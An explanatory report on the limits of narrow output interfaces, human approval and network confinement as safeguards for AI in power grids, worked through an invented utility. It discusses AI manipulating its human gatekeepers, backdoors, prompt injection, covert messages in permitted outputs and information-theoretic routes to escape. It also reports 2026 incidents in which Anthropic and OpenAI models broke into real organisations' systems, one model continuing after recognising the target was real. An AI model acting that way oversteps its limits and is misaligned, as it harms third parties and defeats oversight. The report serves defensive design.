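# Narrow interfaces and human approval as limits on harm from AI in critical infrastructure

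## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure endangers life or the economy, such as power, water, transport, communications and payments. Governments define it slightly differently. The United States counts 16 sectors, including dams and chemical plants, according to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a manual from the US standards institute. The European Union counts 11, according to Sharma and Pursiainen's *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026). All of these sectors rely to some degree on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Unlike a mistake in an office program, a wrong command in OT can directly cause a physical change, such as opening a valve or tripping a breaker.

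AI models are now entering these systems, mostly as advisers. Utilities use them to forecast demand and decide which equipment to repair first, as Wilden reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026). ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the grid operator for most of Texas, describes machine-learning tools that can give control-room staff recommendations in real time. The people who build and run such tools tend to answer worries about them by saying that the model only suggests and a person decides. "The machine never makes a decision," said the head of the company behind SMART, the US Federal Aviation Administration's new traffic-planning software, in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). A few weeks later, the software reached all 22 of the agency's en route centres, as Ryan reported in *FAA Expands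 AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026).

### The argument and its two premises

Written out in full, the reassurance looks like this:

1. The model can send only a few simple outputs.
2. A person stands between those outputs and the equipment.
3. Therefore a model that goes wrong can do little harm.

The rest of this report uses an invented power utility as its example. The utility's model monitors one feeder, a local distribution line that carries power from a substation to homes and shops, and recommends one of 16 voltage settings every five minutes. An operator in the control room decides whether to apply the setting.

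"Few" and "simple" are separate claims about the interface. "Few" concerns bandwidth, the amount of information, measured in bits, that a channel can carry in a given time. One bit can distinguish 2 possibilities and four bits can distinguish 16, so the utility's model sends four bits every five minutes when it chooses one of its 16 settings. "Simple" concerns the permitted outputs, the complete list of messages or commands that the interface lets the model send. If an engineer replaced one of the 16 settings with "disconnect the feeder", the list would be much more dangerous, even though the bandwidth would be the same.

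The narrow interface and human approval are separate safeguards, and either can fail while the other still works. The interface limits the model's options before the operator reviews its recommendation. It fails if the list contains a harmful option, or if the model has another route to the equipment, such as a maintenance login left open by mistake. Approval fails if the operator cannot tell a bad recommendation from a good one, or has stopped trying to. If the operator approves everything, the interface still limits the harm to what the worst of the 16 settings can cause. If a software fault lets the model send any number, an alert operator may still reject setting 40.

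Having both safeguards is attractive because each can cover for the other. This works only if they don't fail at the same time, and a single false voltage reading can defeat both. The reading leads the model to pick the wrong setting, the setting is on the list of permitted ones, and the operator finds it sensible after checking it against the same reading. Safety engineers call this a common cause failure. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore needs evidence for each premise and some reason to think that one fault will not defeat both safeguards.

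### One signal, from sensor to equipment

NIST describes an ordinary control loop, without AI, as three devices around a physical process. A sensor measures some property of the process. A controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, carries out the command. Operators watch the loop and adjust its targets through a human-machine interface, usually a screen. Where the equipment is spread over a wide area, as in electricity distribution, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers the readings at a control centre and sends commands back.

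The utility has put its model in the middle of such a system. At 4:05 on a hot afternoon, a sensor near the far end of the feeder reads 113 volts, where customers should be getting about 120. Air conditioners are drawing heavy current, which lowers the voltage along the line. A small field computer sends the reading to the control centre, where the SCADA server stores it and passes a copy to the model. The model combines the reading with the weather forecast and past demand and outputs the number 12. The feeder is currently at setting 9.

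The recommendation then passes through the interface, a few lines of conventional software that accept only a whole number from 1 to 16. The software displays "12" on the operator's screen, but it would discard any text written to persuade the operator. The operator compares the reading, the present setting and the recommended one, agrees, and sends the command from the console. The command travels back through the SCADA system to a voltage regulator, a transformer with an adjustable output, which raises the voltage. Five minutes later the sensor reads 118 and the cycle starts again.

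Every later link in the chain relies on the sensor's readings. NIST lists false information sent to operators as a possible incident, and says someone might send it to hide a change already made or to provoke the operator into a wrong action. The model is the hardest link to inspect, and the interface is the easiest because an engineer can read all of it in an afternoon. The operator's attention varies with the hour and the workload. The voltage regulator at the end of the chain may have a hard limit, which is a bound that equipment or simple software enforces and that neither the model nor the operator can override in normal operation. For example, a hard limit can stop the regulator from going above a safe voltage, regardless of who sent the command.

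The five-minute cycle also matters, because human approval takes time. Control loops run on cycles from milliseconds to minutes, and NIST points out that people may be unable to meet the faster timings reliably. The utility can use human approval because voltage adjustments on this feeder can usually be delayed while somebody reads a screen. A relay must cut off a short circuit too quickly for a person to approve it first, so the argument's second premise does not hold for equipment of that kind.

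### Advice, control and the person's place

In advisory use, the model recommends an action and a person carries it out. In active control, the model's output changes equipment, orders or payments without a person acting first. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses this distinction throughout. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with other US agencies and partners in six other countries. For systems that only recommend, it suggests putting the recommendations through the company's existing process for approving changes. It advises caution with systems that influence control directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

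A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve an action before it goes ahead, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Sharma and Pursiainen call this the crucial distinction among the forms of oversight they compare. They would require approval for high-consequence decisions such as restoring service after a failure, accept supervision for steady operation, and leave millisecond balancing of the grid to automation.

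NIST uses "human in the loop" less strictly, applying it to a monitoring system in which a sensor raises an alarm and a person goes to look, without approving anything a machine proposed. When a vendor promises a human in the loop, it therefore helps to ask whether the system will act if the human does nothing. If it won't, the phrase fits in the strict sense.

Suppose the utility, to avoid delays, changes its software so that each recommended setting takes effect after 60 seconds unless the operator cancels it. The same operator still sees the same four bits on the same screen, but the utility has moved from advisory use to active control with a human on the loop. The second premise of its safety argument is now false.

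### Three sources of harm

The safeguards have to cope with a model that is mistaken, one that an outsider has tampered with, and one that is pursuing something its operators did not intend. The differences between these cases affect how the safeguards should be designed.

Honest error is the everyday case. The utility's model may have been trained on data from years when few houses on the feeder had solar panels, so its advice gets worse as more panels are installed. CISA calls this gradual decline model drift. Performance can also worsen suddenly. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns of erratic decisions during a natural disaster or another emergency that the training data hardly covers. A model that keeps recommending "no change" while the voltage falls is also making an error, one of omission. Large language models can also invent plausible answers, which is partly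 why CISA says they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

An outsider can also cause the same wrong number deliberately. An attacker might falsify the sensor readings, corrupt the training data, or plant instructions in text that a language model will read, which is called prompt injection. Sharma and Pursiainen describe backdoors that leave a model working normally until a chosen trigger sets them off. Unlike an honest error such as model drift, an attack can be timed for the hottest hour of the year, and the attacker may alter what the operator sees at the same time.

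The remaining case is a model whose aim differs from what its operators intended. In a mild example from RAND, an AI might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes if that would improve the grid's performance. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a much stronger case. It argues that most AIs confined to answering questions would still have a motive to gain control by manipulating the people who read the answers. If that is right, the model is also trying to influence the reviewer, and the approval step loses much of its value as an independent check.

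The strong version is far-fetched for a small forecasting model like the utility's. But designers should not rule it out for a general-purpose language model acting as an agent, meaning software that plans and takes steps on its own. Such agents may come to be used in the same part of the grid. According to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, the US Department of Energy has funded a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for distribution systems. A utility that replaces its forecaster with an agent but keeps the same interface and operator is using those safeguards for a different problem from the one they were meant to solve.

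The list of 16 settings limits the damage equally whatever the cause, but human approval works better against some causes than others. An operator has a fair chance of catching a clumsy error, a poor chance of catching an attacker who also controls the screen, and an unknown chance of catching a model that chooses outputs because they are likely to be approved. Afterwards, it may be hard to tell which of these happened. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

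### Where the idea comes from

Both premises come from proposals to confine a very powerful AI to answering questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford University, examines an "Oracle", an AI that cannot move anything and communicates with people only by text. The paper suggests limiting its output, in the extreme case to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so that it would need much longer to persuade anyone. (The low-bandwidth Oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke is a later design of this kind.) It treats the human gatekeeper as a separate weakness. It cites experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played the confined AI and persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three attempts out of five, though each gatekeeper stood to earn ten dollars by refusing. The paper adds that limiting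 output does not remove this weakness, because an AI can still steer people through the content of its answers. It concludes that an Oracle is safer than an AI free to act, and that physical confinement is always worth having but is never sufficient. The utility's model is nothing like a superintelligence, but its operator's job is harder in one respect, because the operator faces a new recommendation 288 times a day, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had to hold to only one decision.

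### The order of work

Before any of this, CISA would have the owner ask whether an established method already does the job. For feeder voltage, conventional automatic regulators do. If the model still seems worth having, the order of the remaining steps matters because each depends on decisions made in the earlier ones.

1. Limit the outputs. Write down the complete list of permitted outputs and ask, for each entry, what would happen if the model sent it at the worst possible moment. The utility has 16 such questions to answer. Strike out any setting that nobody needs.
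2. Limit the reach. Find every other path from the model to the equipment and close it. CISA prefers designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the model and gives it no standing access in return. Settle the fallback here too, meaning the manual or conventional automatic operation that takes over when somebody switches the model off.
3. Design the approval. Only with the list and the paths fixed does anyone know what the operator will have to judge. Decide what the screen shows besides the recommendation, how long the operator has, and what follows if the operator does nothing. A reading from a second, independent sensor is worth more here than a longer explanation from the model.
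4. Test the whole arrangement, including the person. CISA recommends starting on equipment built for testing, moving to realistic systems that serve no customers, and only then going into live operation. The results hold for the arrangement that the utility tested, so a new model, a longer list or an extra connection sends the work back to the first step.

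## How far a narrow channel limits harm

### Counting bits

The amount of information a message can carry depends on how many different messages the sender could have sent. A choice among n options carries at most log2(n) bits, where log2(n) is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to n. Each of the utility's recommendations is a choice among 16 options, so it carries at most 4 bits, and a day's 288 recommendations carry at most 1,152 bits.

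A recommendation carries the full 4 bits only if all 16 settings are equally likely. If the model recommended one usual setting 90% of the time and spread the rest evenly over the other 15, each recommendation would carry about 0.86 bits on average. A safety argument should still use the 4-bit figure, because a model that has gone wrong may recommend settings in a different pattern. The count should also include everything else the model can vary. If it could choose the second at which each recommendation appeared, 300 possible times and 16 settings would give it 4,800 options, or just over 12 bits. Releasing recommendations on a fixed schedule brings the figure back to 4 bits.

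The information in text is harder to measure. Suppose the utility let the model attach a 200-word advisory note, which would run to about 1,200 characters with spaces and punctuation. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated how much information English carries by having a person guess a text one letter at a time. The more often the guesses are right, the less information each new letter adds. Given the preceding 100 letters, the person's first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From these results, Shannon estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. At roughly one bit per character, the note would carry about 1,200 bits.

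Researchers have since repeated the guessing game with language models on a far larger scale, and the results support the estimate. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports the equivalent of about 3.7 bits per token. A token is a chunk of three or four characters, so this is again about one bit per character. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) tested four models on web text and got results within Shannon's bounds when the models saw the preceding 100 characters. The figure kept falling slowly as the models saw more of the preceding text, out to about 10,000 characters.

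These estimates are all for ordinary English. A model that could send any string of letters and spaces could fit up to 4.75 bits into each character, or about 5,700 bits into the same note. An operator would notice a page of random letters, but a program reading the note might not.

By this count, one advisory note carries about as much information as a day's 288 voltage settings. But an AI could use the note to ask the operator to open a breaker, share a password or ignore an alarm, which it could not do through the settings.

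### The low-bandwidth Oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke's low-bandwidth Oracle is the most careful version of the narrow-interface idea. It works like this:

1. Before the Oracle runs, people write a short list of permitted answers and satisfy themselves that each one is safe.
2. They ask a question, and the Oracle picks an answer from the list.
3. They check the answer and reward the Oracle if it is right.
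4. They end the session before asking anything else, so that the Oracle has nothing to gain beyond the reward for this one question.

This design limits harm by restricting the Oracle to a list of answers that people have already judged harmless, even if it wants to manipulate its users. If the list contains a harmful answer, low bandwidth offers no protection, because the Oracle can send that answer in a single message. Low bandwidth is useful because it keeps the list short enough to check. An engineer can think through 16 settings one by one, but nobody can do that for every possible 200-word note.

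Each answer on the list must also be safe in every condition in which the Oracle might give it. Setting 16 may be right for the utility's feeder on the hottest afternoon of the year but far too high at three in the morning, when the air conditioners are off. The engineers must either remove it from the list or have the conventional software refuse it when demand is low.

The design's other main assumption is that the questions are separate episodes. Armstrong and O'Rorke give an example of what can go wrong. Two Oracles each supply 5 bits of a 10-bit answer, which causes no problem if people can verify the first half before they ask for the second. But if people can check only the complete answer, each Oracle could deliver half of a dangerous message, and both would gain when somebody read it. Armstrong and O'Rorke conclude that the design suits problems that people can break into small questions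 and verify one at a time.

The utility's model doesn't fit this description very well. Each setting changes the voltage the model reads five minutes later, so one answer affects the next question. If the engineers also trained the model to keep the voltage steady over a whole day, it may accept a worse result now for a better one this evening. That is sensible behaviour for a voltage controller, but it means the utility can't rely on the safety argument for a low-bandwidth Oracle just because its interface is limited to 4 bits.

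### The counterfactual Oracle

A short list doesn't remove an Oracle's motive to influence people, and even a system that only makes predictions may have such a motive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a prediction can change the chance of its own outcome. For example, a forecast that a company's shares will fall to zero could bankrupt it by scaring away investors and customers. When several forecasts would each come true if announced, a predictor scored on what actually happens could, at least in principle, pick whichever suits it, according to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026).

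Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual Oracle removes this motive by rewarding only the answers that nobody reads:

1. The Oracle receives a question and produces an answer, which stays sealed.
2. A random draw that the Oracle cannot predict or influence decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure is small.
3. If the draw says "erase", nobody sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the Oracle its reward.
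4. If the draw says "keep", people read the answer and use it, and the Oracle gets no reward.

The Oracle can earn a reward only when its answer has influenced nobody, so its best policy is to answer as if nobody will read it.

The utility could use this design for forecasts. Suppose the model predicts at four o'clock that the sensor will read 112 volts at five. The operator sees the forecast and raises the setting, and at five the sensor reads 118. Ordinary scoring would mark the useful forecast as wrong, and the model might learn to make forecasts that provoke a predictable reaction from the operator. A counterfactual Oracle would instead learn to forecast what the voltage would be if the operator never saw the forecast, which is what the operator needs to know. The design is less suitable for recommendations. If nobody reads a recommended setting, nobody tries it, so the utility has no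 outcome to score unless it accepts an expert's choice as the right answer.

One of several objections in *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, an online discussion of the design, is that learning becomes very slow if erasures are rare. With a forecast every five minutes and a 1-in-1,000 chance of erasure, the utility's model would learn from one forecast every three and a half days. A participant suggests training the model beforehand and using the erased forecasts only to keep it up to date, which would probably work for a feeder.

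The other objections are harder to meet. People still read most of the answers, so a harmful one could get through by accident. The design's defenders reply that nothing in the training pushes the Oracle towards such an answer, so it could produce one only by chance. The automatic scorer also has to withstand tampering by the Oracle, and one critic in the discussion argues that this just moves the original problem to a different machine. The Oracle's goal must also be limited to its present question. If the goal included the success of later copies of itself, the Oracle could still have a reason to manipulate people.

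Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, say that earlier work tried to contain an AI that was already finished. They propose instead to train a predictor that never develops a preference about outcomes. The training rewards it for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for what happens when people use its predictions. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the risk of specified harms. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the software withholds the answer and can switch to a fallback. Under stated assumptions, they prove that this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

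The proof would not help the utility much, even if all its assumptions hold. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, which are the everyday risk for a voltage model. Their argument also covers only harms that require many coordinated errors and could not happen by chance. If one entry on a list of 16 is "disconnect the feeder", a single random error can select it.

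### The information-theoretic case for confinement

Some arguments for confinement don't depend on the model's motives at all. They start from the idea that nothing can steer a system precisely without information about it, however intelligent it is. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a result of this kind. They measure uncertainty about a system as entropy, in bits. For example, a system that is equally likely to be in any of 16 states has an entropy of 4 bits. Controlling a system means, among other things, reducing that uncertainty by pushing the system towards particular states. Their theorem compares a controller that observes the system before acting with one that acts blindly:

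reduction with observation ≤ best reduction without observation + information gathered

Each bit that the controller gathers about the system therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty. The simplest case in their paper amounts to a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, with a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the switch achieves nothing, because the switch is still equally likely to be on or off after a blind flip. If the controller learns the switch's position, which is one bit of information, it can ensure that the switch ends up off.

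The case for confinement follows from this theorem. If breaking out of the utility's network takes a certain amount of information about it, such as addresses, passwords and the habits of the staff, a model with less than that cannot break out reliably, even if it is far more intelligent than the people guarding it. The theorem also applies to the choice among the 16 settings, which can reflect at most 4 bits of information about the feeder. Each recommendation can therefore remove at most 4 bits of uncertainty beyond what the best fixed setting would remove.

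One reply is that an action can do great damage without any information about the system's state. Opening the feeder's breaker brings the customers' voltage to zero, whatever it was before. In the theorem, this is part of the entropy reduction that a controller can achieve without observing anything. Touchette and Lloyd note that a controller needs no information when its actions force many different starting states into one. The theorem limits how precisely a model can steer a system, but much of the harm in infrastructure doesn't require precise steering.

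Another reply is that a small amount of information can give a large amount of control. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a forum post about a simplified world made of bits, imagines a rule that carries out a command of any length if the command begins with the right password. Whoever learns the password gains far more control than its length would suggest, like a thief who learns the password to a bank account. A commenter objected that the thief must already know how banking works, and that this knowledge should be counted too. The post's author agreed that the thief needs this knowledge but said it can be very compact, since it doesn't have to include the bank's source code. The post concludes that there is no limit to how much control one bit can give if the world is already set up for it.

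A narrow channel can still allow a lot of harm in a power grid, because engineers built control centres so that a small signal could move a large amount of power. A general-purpose language model also knows a great deal about grids, computers and people from its training, before the utility sends it any readings. The argument that confinement limits harm is therefore much stronger for a small forecaster trained only on feeder data than for a language model in the same position.

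### From bits to dollars

Limiting the number of bits in a command does not reliably limit the harm it can do, so the harm has to be measured directly. A command to open a breaker carries one bit, because a breaker is either open or closed, but it can black out every home on the feeder. Changing a voltage setting from 9 to 10 takes up to four bits and might only make the lights slightly brighter.

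A simple bound does this:

harm ≤ r × T × h

Here r is the number of actions per hour, T is the number of hours until someone stops them, and h is the worst harm that one action can do. The utility's model can change the setting 12 times an hour. Suppose a fault goes unnoticed for 2 hours, and the worst setting at the worst moment costs $5,000 in damaged appliances and claims (an invented figure). The harm is then at most 12 × 2 × $5,000, or $120,000. This calculation assumes that the operator approves every bad recommendation until someone notices the problem, so it measures the protection from the interface alone.

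Cutting the list from 16 settings to 8 shortens each recommendation by one bit, but it lowers the bound only if it removes the most harmful setting, because the formula doesn't include the number of bits. Allowing one change an hour instead of 12 would reduce the bound to $10,000.

The engineers can set r in software and estimate h by studying the list. T is less certain because it depends on when somebody notices the fault. If the fault starts at 11 p.m. and nobody sees it until 7 a.m., the bound rises to $480,000. T should therefore come from a test or past incidents rather than a supervisor's belief that staff would spot the fault quickly.

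The bound also assumes that total harm is the sum of the harm from each action, which is false when actions are safe individually but harmful in sequence. Setting 4 and setting 12 might each be acceptable, but a model that switches between them every five minutes makes the voltage regulator move 24 times in two hours. If the regulator normally moves ten times a day, that is more than two days of wear. A voltage that does no harm for five minutes may also overheat motors if it lasts all day. The engineers could keep the bound valid by defining h as the worst harm an action could do after any series of earlier ones. But 24 choices among 16 settings give about 8 × 10^28 sequences, too many to check individually, so they would need rules that exclude whole classes of sequences, such as a limit on the number of changes per hour. A series of permitted settings could also carry a hidden message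 to an outsider, which checking each setting separately would not reveal.

The bound also does not hold for cascading failures. When a power line disconnects, its current shifts to neighbouring lines. If one of them overloads, it disconnects too and shifts a larger load to the rest. A single action can then cause harm that spreads far beyond the feeder where it began and keeps growing after someone has stopped the model. The relevant time here is the time to harm, rather than T. This is the time between the wrong action and the point after which its damage cannot be undone. If lines start to overload within minutes, stopping the model after two hours is too late.

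Something similar can happen when a utility copies a safe design. If the same model runs 200 feeders and one fault affects them all, the separate bounds add up to $24 million. Even that may be too low, because 200 feeders that raise their voltage together draw more power from the same transmission lines, and a study of one feeder would not have included that effect. An engineer using the formula should therefore apply it to everything that one fault can affect.

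### Restricting what the model receives

The utility can limit what the model receives as well as what it sends. An outsider might use any input to attack the system, for example by falsifying a sensor reading or hiding instructions in a maintenance report. Removing an input closes that route. It also leaves a model with bad intentions less information to plan with, which is part of the case for confinement.

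The same theorem implies that a controller with less information about the feeder is less able to correct the feeder's voltage. It is also less likely to detect a false reading. Suppose the utility gives its model only the reading from the far end of the line, and the sensor there sticks at 113 volts while the true voltage is 120. The model recommends moving the regulator from setting 9 to 12. Five minutes later the reading is still 113, so the model recommends 15 and then 16. If each step adds about 1.7 volts, as it did on the hot afternoon, customers now receive about 132 volts unless a hard limit stops the regulator first. Every recommendation is on the permitted list and looks reasonable to an operator who sees only the same sensor.

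The model could have detected the fault if it had a record of its own past settings, because the voltage reading was not responding to them. This record comes from the utility's own system, so adding it gives an outsider little opportunity to interfere. It would reveal a stuck sensor but perhaps not an attacker, who could make the false reading rise a little after every change. To detect the attacker, the utility needs a measurement from another source, such as customers' meters or a sensor at the substation. That measurement should travel by a different route, because if both readings pass through the same field computer, whoever controls it can falsify both.

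The utility should therefore choose inputs by what they add and how easily someone could abuse them. A maintenance report written in ordinary language adds little to a voltage decision and could contain almost anything, so the utility can leave it out. A second voltage reading adds a great deal, and simple software can reject any value outside a plausible range. The utility can also send the substation reading to the operator's screen and keep it from the model. An attacker who manipulates the model then has to falsify a separate measurement to deceive the operator, and the extra sensor doesn't give attackers a new way to influence the model.

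## Restricting what the model can reach and change

The list of 16 settings limits the utility's model only on the path that the engineers built for it. The model's computer also connects to the SCADA server for readings, a weather service for forecasts, and the model's supplier for updates. If any of these connections leads to the voltage regulator, the list no longer limits the harm. A simple forecaster would never look for such a route, but an outsider who took over its computer would, and an agent built on a language model might.

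Closing these routes takes seven steps:

1. List every path into and out of the model.
2. Place each path on the Purdue model, a standard map of industrial networks.
3. Remove the model's write access, meaning its ability to change anything.
4. Move data out of the OT network through a one-way link.
5. Fix the permitted outputs.
6. Set hard limits and rate limits on the equipment, with an independent safety system behind them.
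7. Build the fallback.

Much of this follows the guidance that CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published with seven other agencies on 3 December 2025. The guidance is voluntary. It also gives no figures for the thresholds it recommends, so each utility has to choose its own. Some of the advice leaves room for exceptions. For example, the US National Security Agency's summary of the guidance recommends that owners push data out to a separate AI system "where appropriate" (NSA, 2025).

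### Listing every path

A network diagram is a good place to start, but it shows only what engineers meant to connect. The utility's engineers also talk to the people who installed the model and read the supplier's contract. They end up with this list:

| Path | Purpose | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the SCADA server | Fetches voltage readings | The model's account can also send commands |
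| Weather service on the internet | Supplies forecasts | Contact with any other website |
| Supplier's cloud | Delivers updates and collects usage data | Unreviewed software comes in and grid data goes out |
| Remote maintenance login | Lets the supplier make repairs | Full control of the model's computer |
| Shared installation password | Saved time during installation | Access to every machine that still accepts it |
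| Operator's screen | Shows the recommended setting | Nothing else, as long as the software accepts only 1 to 16 |

The utility needs the supplier's cooperation to close some of these paths. CISA advises owners to ask whether a product can run on their own premises, or at least without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. The contract should also specify when the operator can switch AI features off. Some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need the internet to work, so the list should include equipment that the utility did not buy as an AI system.

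Shared passwords don't appear on a network diagram. If an installer used the same password on the model's computer and the SCADA server, anyone who finds it on the first machine can log in to the second. CISA recommends that logs identify the AI separately from people and other machines. Giving the model its own account makes this possible and lets the utility withdraw the model's rights without locking out an engineer.

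The engineers then test the list by trying to reach the internet, the regulator and every console from the model's computer, and by recording that computer's traffic for a month. The recording could miss a path that opens only once a year, for example to renew a licence. The list also becomes outdated when somebody adds a connection, so the engineers should repeat the test after every change.

### Two boundaries that were wider than their owners believed

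In two incidents in 2026, AI models reached real systems that their developers had not meant them to enter. Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during security tests. In each test, a model's task was to break into an invented company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet.

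Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that provided the test environment, and says neither company knew about the open connection. In a slightly different account, a source told Axios that the environment had internet access to make the tests realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

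In the most serious incident, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of one organisation's live data. In another test, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. One of these was at a security company, and the model then entered that company's systems. In the third, a model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The earliest incidents took place in April, and Anthropic found all three in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

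Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were carrying out their assigned task and mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. The company based this assessment on its own records and was still discussing an independent review when it published the report. It acknowledges that one model continued its attack after recognising that the system was real. In either case, the boundary existed only in the written instructions. Anthropic says that checking every internet path before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

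The other incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

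OpenAI told the agency in charge of the portal that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. Its review found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend" while looking up answers.

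OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not notify the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. According to Information Age, the notification email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff noticed it a day and a half later. The prime minister criticised the delay and said investigators would also look at why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The government has since set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

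The portal was meant to give the public statistics, but the agent could read its internal files and even create a new one. The utility should therefore check what each "read-only" connection allows. The delays also matter for T, the time in the harm formula until someone stops the model. If the utility cannot see what its model's computer is doing, it has little reason to assume that T will be two hours.

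### Placing the paths on the Purdue model

The Purdue model sorts the devices in an industrial network by their distance from the physical process. CISA calls it a widely accepted framework and gives examples of how AI could be used at each level:

| Level | Contents | The utility's equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Voltage sensor, regulator | Source of training data |
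| 1 | Local controllers | Field computer, regulator's controller | Small models that detect anomalies or balance load |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | SCADA server, operator's console | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site or region | Database of past readings, the AI model | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Email, billing, repair tickets | Language models and agents for office work and data analysis |

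CISA expects predictive models like the utility's to be used mainly at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically belong at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network.

As a rule, each level should communicate only with its neighbours, and a buffer network should separate levels 3 and 4. The engineers therefore note where every path on their list starts and ends. The SCADA link runs from level 2 to level 3, which is normal. The supplier's maintenance login starts outside the company and leads straight to level 3, bypassing the business network and the buffer. The engineers should close that path first.

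The map helps the engineers set priorities, but it doesn't block any access. It can also be misleading about equipment that has its own internet connection. A solar inverter, which converts the output of solar panels into grid current, belongs at the bottom of the map, yet it may connect directly to its manufacturer's cloud. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) cites a study that found 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major vendors. Attackers might have used these vulnerabilities to take over whole fleets of inverters.

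### Removing write access

The utility's model only reads data and recommends a number, so it doesn't need to change anything in the OT network. The engineers give it a read-only account on a copy of the data stored outside the SCADA server, and cancel the shared password. They enable the supplier's login only for agreed repairs and route it through the same controlled gateway as other remote access. Updates arrive as files, which the engineers test before installing. A separate program fetches the weather forecast from one address and passes on only the numbers, so the model's computer no longer needs internet access.

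If the utility wanted active control, the model would need some write access. CISA advises owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, for safety and because AI systems may be too slow for the equipment's timing requirements. Where an AI system changes control logic, CISA recommends requiring a person to step in at certain points. A safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the equipment's state could trigger this intervention. The utility could also let the model write only one value, the number of the setting.

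Without write access, the model can't send a command to the regulator, and neither can an attacker who has taken over its computer. But the operator can still send a harmful command on the model's advice. Permissions are also software settings, so an administrator might widen them to fix an urgent problem and forget to change them back.

### Moving data out by one-way transfer

A data diode, the usual device for a one-way hardware link, sends data through an optical fibre with a transmitter at the OT end and only a receiver at the other, so no change to permissions or settings can make it carry a message back. A firewall that allows only outgoing connections is cheaper but weaker, because replies still come back through it and somebody could change its rules.

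CISA prefers pushing data out of the operational technology (OT) network without giving the AI system standing access, so that the system doesn't become a permanent route for attacks on that network. If the data has to cross into business networks, CISA suggests one-way transfer and a holding area where people can audit what passes through.

The operator reads the model's recommendation on a second screen, which sits beside the console and is connected only to the model's network, then types the number into the console. This takes a few seconds and allows typing errors, so the console should reject anything outside 1 to 16. If the utility wanted the number to appear on the console automatically, it would need a separate inward link that accepts only that number, and it would have to add the link to the list of paths.

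One-way transfer prevents an attacker from entering the OT network through the model's data link. However, an operator can still follow the model's bad advice and enter a harmful setting, and false sensor readings can still reach the model.

The data that leaves the network needs protection too. CISA warns that attackers could use centrally stored operational data to plan a more targeted attack, and that network diagrams and configuration records stay useful to them for a long time. The utility should send the model only the voltages, settings and demand figures required for its task.

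### Permitted outputs, hard limits and rate limits

The utility already has its list of permitted outputs, with the highest settings blocked when demand is low, but the engineers still have to decide where to check commands against it. If the check runs on the model's computer, anyone who controls that computer can remove it, so the check belongs on the operator's console. Even there, it would not stop a command that bypasses the console, such as one sent through a forgotten login on the regulator.

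To cover that route too, the engineers put the hard limit in the regulator's controller. In the United States, customers should normally receive between 114 and 126 volts, which is within 5% of 120. The utility sets the controller to block any change that would raise the regulator's output above 126 volts. With this limit, the regulator in the stuck-sensor example would have stopped at setting 12, at about 125 volts instead of 132. The limit works here because the controller measures the voltage itself and doesn't use the faulty sensor.

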